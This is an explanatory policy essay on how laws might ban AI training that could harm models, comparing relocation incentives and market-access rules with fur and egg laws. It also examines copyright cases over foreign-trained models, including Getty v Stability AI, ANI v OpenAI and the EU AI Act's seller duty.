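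Many sponsors want to keep people responsible for what their machines do. Cody Maynard, whose bill passed Oklahoma's House 94 to 2, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies should not be able to blame it for accidents, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). Buczek (2026) reports in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* that a Kentucky legislator has a similar aim for criminal law.

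These laws would not necessarily prevent a ban on harmful training. Tennessee's law excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, but Parliament banned fur farms even though mink are not legal persons either. Missouri's bill would be a bigger obstacle, because it would class AI systems as "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law. If it passed, legislators who wanted to protect AI from suffering would first have to repeal or amend it.

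Tennessee came closest to banning a kind of AI training, though its aim was to protect people. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to give emotional support, act as a companion or simulate a human being. It did not prohibit buying a companion model lawfully trained in another state. Legislators then replaced the whole text with an order to study AI and report by the end of January 2027, according to LegiList's *SB 1493*.

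### What a training ban might forbid

Tennessee's first draft also shows how hard it is to define forbidden training. A developer usually trains a general model first, and the same firm or a customer then adapts it for a purpose such as companionship. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* raises the question of when in this process a developer or customer "knowingly" trains a companion. A court could at least look at whether the finished model acts as a companion, but if the offence were making a model suffer, the model's behaviour would be weak evidence of whether it had suffered.

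A ban could apply only to developers who set out to make conscious machines, which is roughly the 2024 proposal. It would hardly affect most commercial developers, who want a more capable model. Metzinger's wording also covers anyone who "knowingly risks" creating consciousness, so it could apply much more widely. According to Metzinger, Sebo and Long have argued that decision-makers should take a risk seriously even if its probability is well below 0.1 per cent, and that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is well above that. If legislators accepted both claims, the ban might cover most of the largest training runs.

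Legislators could instead regulate a model's design. Metzinger lists four things a system needs in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
- It can be in states that it wants to end.
- It cannot recognise its self-model as only a model, so it experiences those states as its own.

If he is right, blocking any one of these would prevent suffering. A law might, for example, require that a system always be able to recognize that its picture of itself is a picture. But Metzinger accepts that this would take more computation and might make the system less efficient. Inspectors would also need a test for each condition, and no agreed test exists for the first.

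Rules about methods would be easier to check. In a 2025 paper on AI welfare, the philosopher Adrià Moret argued that reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn rewards and avoid penalties, could harm advanced systems. An inspector could find out whether a developer used it, much as a farm inspector can check for cages. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of researchers and the public, asked about a related proposal that developers identify and avoid the techniques most likely to produce subjective experience.

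Some of the methods a welfare law might restrict also help to protect people. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and many standard safety tests involve deceiving a model about its situation to see how it behaves. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* notes that such practices would be ethically troubling if models had interests. A country that banned them could treat its models better but make them less safe.

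The wording of the ban also affects how many developers would leave. Metzinger thinks that suffering could become commercially attractive if it made a system learn faster in many fields and the system could not switch it off. He also expects competition to push AI research towards countries with low safety standards. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* considers a race to the bottom unlikely, because the benefits of conscious AI are unclear. Each could be right about a different law. Few companies would move to avoid a ban on deliberately building conscious machines, because it would barely affect most of them, but a ban on reinforcement learning would take away one of their main tools.

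### How a developer could train abroad

An AI developer could move a training run abroad without moving its staff, whereas a mink farmer who moves abroad has to build sheds and breed new stock. The developer would rent computing from a company with data centres in a country without the ban, send its code and data there, and supervise the run from its own country. Distance matters little, because no customer is waiting for an answer while a model trains.

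The training run produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. The developer could copy that file to data centres at home and run the model there. Or it could leave the weights abroad and sell access over the internet, so that the model never enters the country and customs officers cannot stop it at the border. A country that wanted to keep out models trained in ways it bans would have to regulate the sale or use of models, for example by allowing onto its market only those trained in an approved way.

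Legislators could try to stop this by making it an offence to direct a banned training run from home, wherever the computers are. The developer might then have to move some engineers abroad or hand the run to a foreign subsidiary, which would cost more. But if the law banned only one stage, such as reinforcement learning, the developer could do the rest of the training at home and run only that stage abroad.

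A market-access condition would be harder to enforce for models than for fur. Officials cannot reliably tell from a model's weights how it was trained. They would need records of the training run and someone with access to the foreign data centre to verify those records. The inspectors who approve fur for Switzerland similarly visit farms.

### When a developer would comply, move or withdraw

Suppose a country bans a harmful training method that one developer there uses. Switching to a lawful method would cost the developer $300 million over the life of its next model. Moving the training abroad would cost $50 million. The developer makes $1 billion in profit from customers in the country before either cost, and its profit from the rest of the world is the same whatever it does.

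Under a training ban alone, the developer keeps its domestic customers wherever it trains. It makes $700 million from them if it complies and $950 million if it moves, so it moves. Whatever the size of the market, the developer will leave whenever moving costs less than complying.

With a market-access condition, a developer that trained abroad using the banned method would lose the $1 billion from its domestic customers and still pay $50 million to move, so it would do better to comply. If those customers were worth only $200 million, it would lose $100 million by complying, so it would move abroad and stop selling in the country.

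| Choice | Training ban alone, customers worth $1 billion | With market-access condition, customers worth $1 billion | With market-access condition, customers worth $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | $700 million | $700 million | −$100 million |
| Use the banned method abroad | $950 million | −$50 million | −$50 million |

With the condition in place, this developer complies if its customers in the country are worth more than $250 million, which is the cost of complying minus the cost of moving. A foreign developer doesn't have to move, so it complies only if its customers there are worth more than $300 million, the full cost of complying. A country whose customers are worth between $250 million and $300 million to each developer might therefore keep its own developer and lose foreign ones.

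Small countries could do better by acting together. If five countries, each worth $200 million to the developer, adopted the same condition, the developer would risk losing $1 billion and would comply. The developer pays for the change in training only once, however many countries ask for it, whereas a fur farmer who has to provide better cages pays for every extra animal.

The developer may also be able to avoid full compliance by training a smaller, lawful model just for this country. Suppose that model cost $120 million to train and customers there would pay as much for it as for the main model. The developer would move its main training abroad, sell the smaller model at home and make $830 million, more than it would by complying fully. The harmful run would still take place. California's egg rule has the same weakness. To prevent this, the country would have to admit only developers that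 had given up the method in all their models, which would interfere much more with what they do in other countries.

### Three kinds of country

Large-scale computing is concentrated in very few countries. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had identified, and China had about 15 per cent. No other country was close to either. Those shares will have changed since then as companies opened new sites.

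In a country with no leading AI developer, such as New Zealand, a ban on harmful training would have no large training runs to stop. It might keep developers from moving runs there, as Bulgaria's fur ban was meant to keep out farms that were closing elsewhere. Otherwise, the country's influence over foreign developers comes from the customers who buy their models, and if those customers are few, the country will probably need allies.

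Britain and France each host a few important developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent company owns data centres in many countries. Mistral is based in Paris and could rent computing power elsewhere. A training ban alone would probably achieve least in countries like these, because they have developers who could move their work abroad.

American states are in a similar position, with even fewer barriers between them. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce told state senators that unclear definitions in the non-sentience bill would deter AI companies from investing in the state, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). The chamber has an interest in saying so, and the bill would not ban any training. But a developer could easily avoid a state training ban by moving the work across the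 border. For example, xAI has a huge data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which borders Mississippi.

A nationwide US ban would be much harder to escape, at least at first. The rest of the world does not have enough spare computing to take over most American training. Developers could build data centres abroad, but this would require chips, electricity and several years. Displacement might start low and rise, as with eggs. The US government could slow the move by restricting exports of advanced chips, as it has done to limit China's access.

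To protect human safety, a bill before Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban buying artificial superintelligence as well as making it. The term means AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, so a company could not lawfully train one overseas and sell it to Americans. It also calls for international agreements to stop other countries from developing one. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

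### How models differ from pelts

Producing more mink pelts means killing more mink, but one training run can serve every customer in the world, so any harm that training does to a model does not grow with sales. The displacement formula, in which producers adjust their output a little at a time, does not fit this case well because a banned run either takes place abroad or does not happen at all.

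One country may find it hard to prevent harmful training by refusing to buy the resulting model. Suppose a training run costs $2 billion and the model will earn $10 billion worldwide, $1 billion of it from one country. If that country refuses the model, the developer still expects $9 billion and goes ahead. The refusal prevents the run only if the developer expects less than $2 billion from everyone else. A country might still refuse because it did not want to take part in the wrong or benefit from it. It might also hope that lower revenue would lead developers to train fewer models later.

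If a model can suffer while it answers questions, the harm from using it would grow with sales, because a company runs more copies to serve more customers. A ban on harmful training would not address this harm.

The second difference is that a model does not wear out or get used up. A country could admit only models trained before a fixed date, as Germany does with embryonic stem cells. Buying one of these models could not cause its training, which had already happened, but the payment might fund the next training run. A developer that earned $1 billion from its old models and spent a third of it on new training would spend over $300 million that way. The country could avoid this by admitting only older models whose weights anyone can download for free, or by buying only from developers that had stopped using the banned method.

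A cut-off date would also come under pressure sooner than Germany's did. German scientists waited six years for a later date. AI models improve so quickly that companies would probably complain within a year or two that foreign rivals had better ones. If developers expected the government to give in and move the date, they would have less reason to stop the harmful training.

The third difference is that a pelt comes from an animal that is already dead, whereas the imported model may itself be the victim. Keeping out a fur coat cannot make things worse for the mink, but if a model can suffer, refusing to admit it may affect what happens to it. The developer might go on running it for customers elsewhere, store the weights or delete them.

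Storage seems the least worrying, since a file that no computer is running probably experiences nothing. Whether deletion would harm the model depends on whether it has an interest in continuing to exist. Metzinger suggests that machines could be free of the craving for existence that evolution gave to humans and other animals. But many models learn from human writing and might have picked up something like that craving from it.

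Allowing the model to be imported would not rescue it, even if the country had rules on how people could treat it, because a developer can sell a copy and keep the original. The sale would create another copy under better conditions and pay the developer that had caused the harm. To help the model itself, the country would have to bargain over every copy, perhaps by offering to buy the weights on condition that the developer stopped running them elsewhere. The developer could then use the money to train a replacement.

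## Copyright rules and AI models trained in other countries

No court has yet had to decide whether a country should admit a model that was harmed by its own training, but copyright law already raises a similar question. To train a model, a developer usually downloads and stores a huge number of pictures or texts, then makes more temporary copies during training. Copyright protects many of these works, and copying them without permission may be illegal in one country and lawful in another.

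Whether British copyright law applies depends mostly on where the copying happened. The European Union (EU) instead attaches a copyright duty to selling a model in the EU, wherever the developer trained it.

### Why Getty dropped its claim about training

Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers. In January 2023 it sued Stability AI, a company registered in England, over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) describes the generator's training in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*. The developers filtered a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web, downloaded the remaining pictures to rented Amazon servers, and copied them again into the memory of the chips doing the training. Stability accepted that at least some of the pictures came from Getty's websites.

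British law covers only copying done in the United Kingdom. Stability was an English company, but the first version of its model grew out of research at German universities. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, a lawyers' guide to the case, Getty hoped to prove that some of the copying had happened in Britain, where some of Stability's staff and contractors worked. Stability had kept few records, and Getty did not properly follow up what it found in them. At the trial in June 2025, Stability's witnesses testified that all the training ran on foreign servers and that nobody had needed to download the pictures to Britain. Getty gave up the claim shortly before closing speeches.

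The High Court therefore never decided whether it is illegal to train a model on other people's work without permission. Smith dismissed the claim in a later ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), but to make clear that the court had not decided the question, she had the order record that Getty had abandoned the claim.

The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train models abroad without being subject to UK copyright law. The Getty case also shows how hard it is to prove where a company trained its model. Getty had a large legal budget and could use the court's power to demand documents, but it still could not establish what happened where.

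### Importing a model

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned imports. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, it is unlawful to import an "infringing copy", other than for private and domestic use, if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement", whatever the law of the country where it was made. A fur law written this way would ban the import of a pelt if farming the animal in England would have been a crime.

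Getty argued that Stable Diffusion failed this test and was an infringing copy, because its developers would have infringed copyright if they had copied Getty's pictures to train it in Britain. Getty did not claim that the model contained any of the pictures.

Stability replied that an "article" has to be a physical object, and a file downloaded from the internet is not one. Smith disagreed. Under the Act, copying includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but courts normally apply old statutes to new technology, so she held that it now includes cloud storage. Otherwise, owners would lose their protection whenever people traded copies electronically.

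She also found that downloading the model to a computer in Britain counted as importing it, and that people there may have done so millions of times. An import rule can therefore apply to a model that never passes through customs.

But this part of the Act does not apply to a model that stays abroad. Stability also ran a website, DreamStudio, where customers typed a request and received a picture from servers outside Britain. The customers never received a copy of the model, and Getty accepted that providing the service did not count as importing it.

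### Why the model was not an infringing copy

Getty lost because Smith decided that an infringing copy must, at least briefly, contain a copy. An earlier judge had ruled that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it contained one of Sony's works. Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained any of Getty's pictures. They record patterns that the model learned from the training pictures. One of the training datasets took up about 220 terabytes, about 64,000 times as much as the 3.44 gigabytes of weights in the early versions.

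Getty pointed out that the Act defines an infringing copy by how it was made. Smith answered that "making" an intangible article means producing the file of weights, not the training that determined the weights. Getty's barrister warned that people could evade the law by copying abroad and importing the results. Smith replied that Parliament could not have intended the import rule to cover a model that was not an infringing copy.

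Laws on animal products avoid this problem because they name the farming method. California can bar a pork chop because of how the farmer kept the sow, even though the meat contains no trace of the sow stall. If a country banned harmful training and then kept out any model "whose making would have been an offence here", a court might treat the model file as separate from the training run, as Smith did. It would be safer to name the forbidden training method and exclude any model trained with it.

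### The appeal and the government's position

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. She thought the appeal had a real prospect of success because no court had considered the question and reasonable lawyers could disagree about the answer. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing at the Court of Appeal. On 23 November 2026, Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still referred to "the current appeal".

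If Getty wins, developers who publish their model weights for British users to download could be liable, while those who keep their weights abroad and sell access would not be. The law would then favour those selling access, even if both groups had copied the same pictures.

Before the judgment, in a consultation that opened in December 2024, ministers said they wanted AI developers operating in Britain to follow British rules on training even if they trained their models elsewhere. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to report on copyright and AI, including systems developed abroad, by March 2026. Neither the consultation nor the duty to report changed the rules for foreign-trained models. Legal 500 still applied the 1988 Act in November 2026 when it considered how a British court would treat AI pictures of the Gruffalo, a children's book character. The character's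 illustrator, Axel Scheffler, has suggested suing in Germany.

An Indian court has given less weight to the location of the servers. The news agency ANI accuses OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of training on its reports without permission. OpenAI cited the Getty case to argue that Indian courts could not hear a claim about training on foreign servers. According to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), the Delhi High Court rejected this argument in July 2026. It treated storage in the United States as one step in a process that began with access to ANI's work in India and ended with answers to Indian users. The court said that if the location of the servers decided the matter, infringers could evade Indian law by moving that step abroad.

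The ruling establishes only that the court may hear the case. The judge refused ANI a temporary order against OpenAI, and the court has not yet decided whether the training was lawful.

### The EU's duty on sellers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Article 53(1)(c) requires any provider that puts such a model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The provider's policy must identify and respect these opt-outs. The duty applies even to models released under open-source licences and to those that customers use only over the internet.

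Recital 106 in the Act's preamble says providers must meet this duty wherever the copying took place. The stated aim is "a level playing field" in which no provider gains an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. California's legislature gave much the same reason for applying its hen rules to eggs from other states.

Suppose an American company trains a model in Nevada on articles copied from a French newspaper whose website carries an opt-out. An American court might decide that the copying was lawful "fair use". The recital implies that the company should have respected the opt-out anyway if it wants to sell the model in France.

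Some copyright scholars doubt that a recital can do this, a problem that João Pedro Quintais of the University of Amsterdam discusses in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (2025). Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding, and the words "regardless of the jurisdiction" appear only in the recital. The article itself requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which, like British copyright law, is territorial. If EU law does not apply to copying in Nevada, the company could say that it has complied without doing anything about that copying.

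The Act's defenders can answer that it regulates sales in Europe and does not make copying in Nevada illegal. The EU often requires foreign producers to meet its standards before selling in its market. This is a good answer to the claim that the EU has no power to impose such a duty, but it does not resolve the problem with the wording. The legislators could have avoided the dispute by putting the words about foreign training in the article.

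The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and, as a last resort, order a model off the market.

These are strong powers, but the duty is modest. The preamble says that the AI Office should not check the training data work by work. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to respect opt-outs when they collect data from the web and to give copyright owners somewhere to complain. An owner who wants damages still has to sue under national copyright law.

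### Which design would suit a welfare rule

A country that wanted to prevent harmful training could copy any of these rules. The table shows which models each rule would cover. The middle column assumes that the import rule names the training method and so avoids the problem that defeated Getty.

| Model | Rule on training at home | Rule on importing copies | Rule on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at home, sold only abroad | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
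| Trained abroad, downloaded at home | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Trained abroad, used at home over the internet | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A sale rule covers both kinds of foreign-trained model. Like a sale ban on fur, it would still allow production for export, so a country that objected to the training itself would need a training ban as well.

A sale rule also makes proof easier. Getty had to show where Stability had trained its model. Under a sale rule, the regulator only has to show that a company sells the model in the country, and can then require the company to prove how it trained the model, as Switzerland does with fur importers.

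The EU's version would be too weak for this purpose, though. A company could write a policy against harmful training and keep using the harmful method, and a regulator that looked mainly at the policy might not notice. To protect models, the law would have to forbid the method itself.

### Where the comparison fails

Copyright protects people and companies that can go to court themselves. Getty could hire lawyers, collect evidence and take its case to appeal. It is also suing Stability in the United States, where most of the training took place. Nearly every country gives authors some protection, so an owner who fails in one country may succeed in another. A model harmed by training could not sue anywhere, so a public regulator, or a charity with a special right to sue, would have to bring the case.

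Copying also sometimes leaves evidence in the finished model. Stable Diffusion produced some pictures with Getty's watermark, which suggested where its training data had come from and let Getty win part of a separate trade mark claim. The experts in the case agreed that the model could produce near copies of some training pictures, although Getty did not show that the model had memorised any of Getty's pictures. A week after Smith's judgment, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and held that the memorisation was itself copying. Harm to a model during training might leave no comparable evidence, and even a model that described suffering might only be repeating what people have written.

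Finally, copying is lawful if the owner consents. Getty, for example, trained its own image generator on pictures it had licensed. A developer that copied without permission can still pay damages or buy a licence later. But a model cannot consent to its training before it exists, and later payment would not undo any suffering the training caused.
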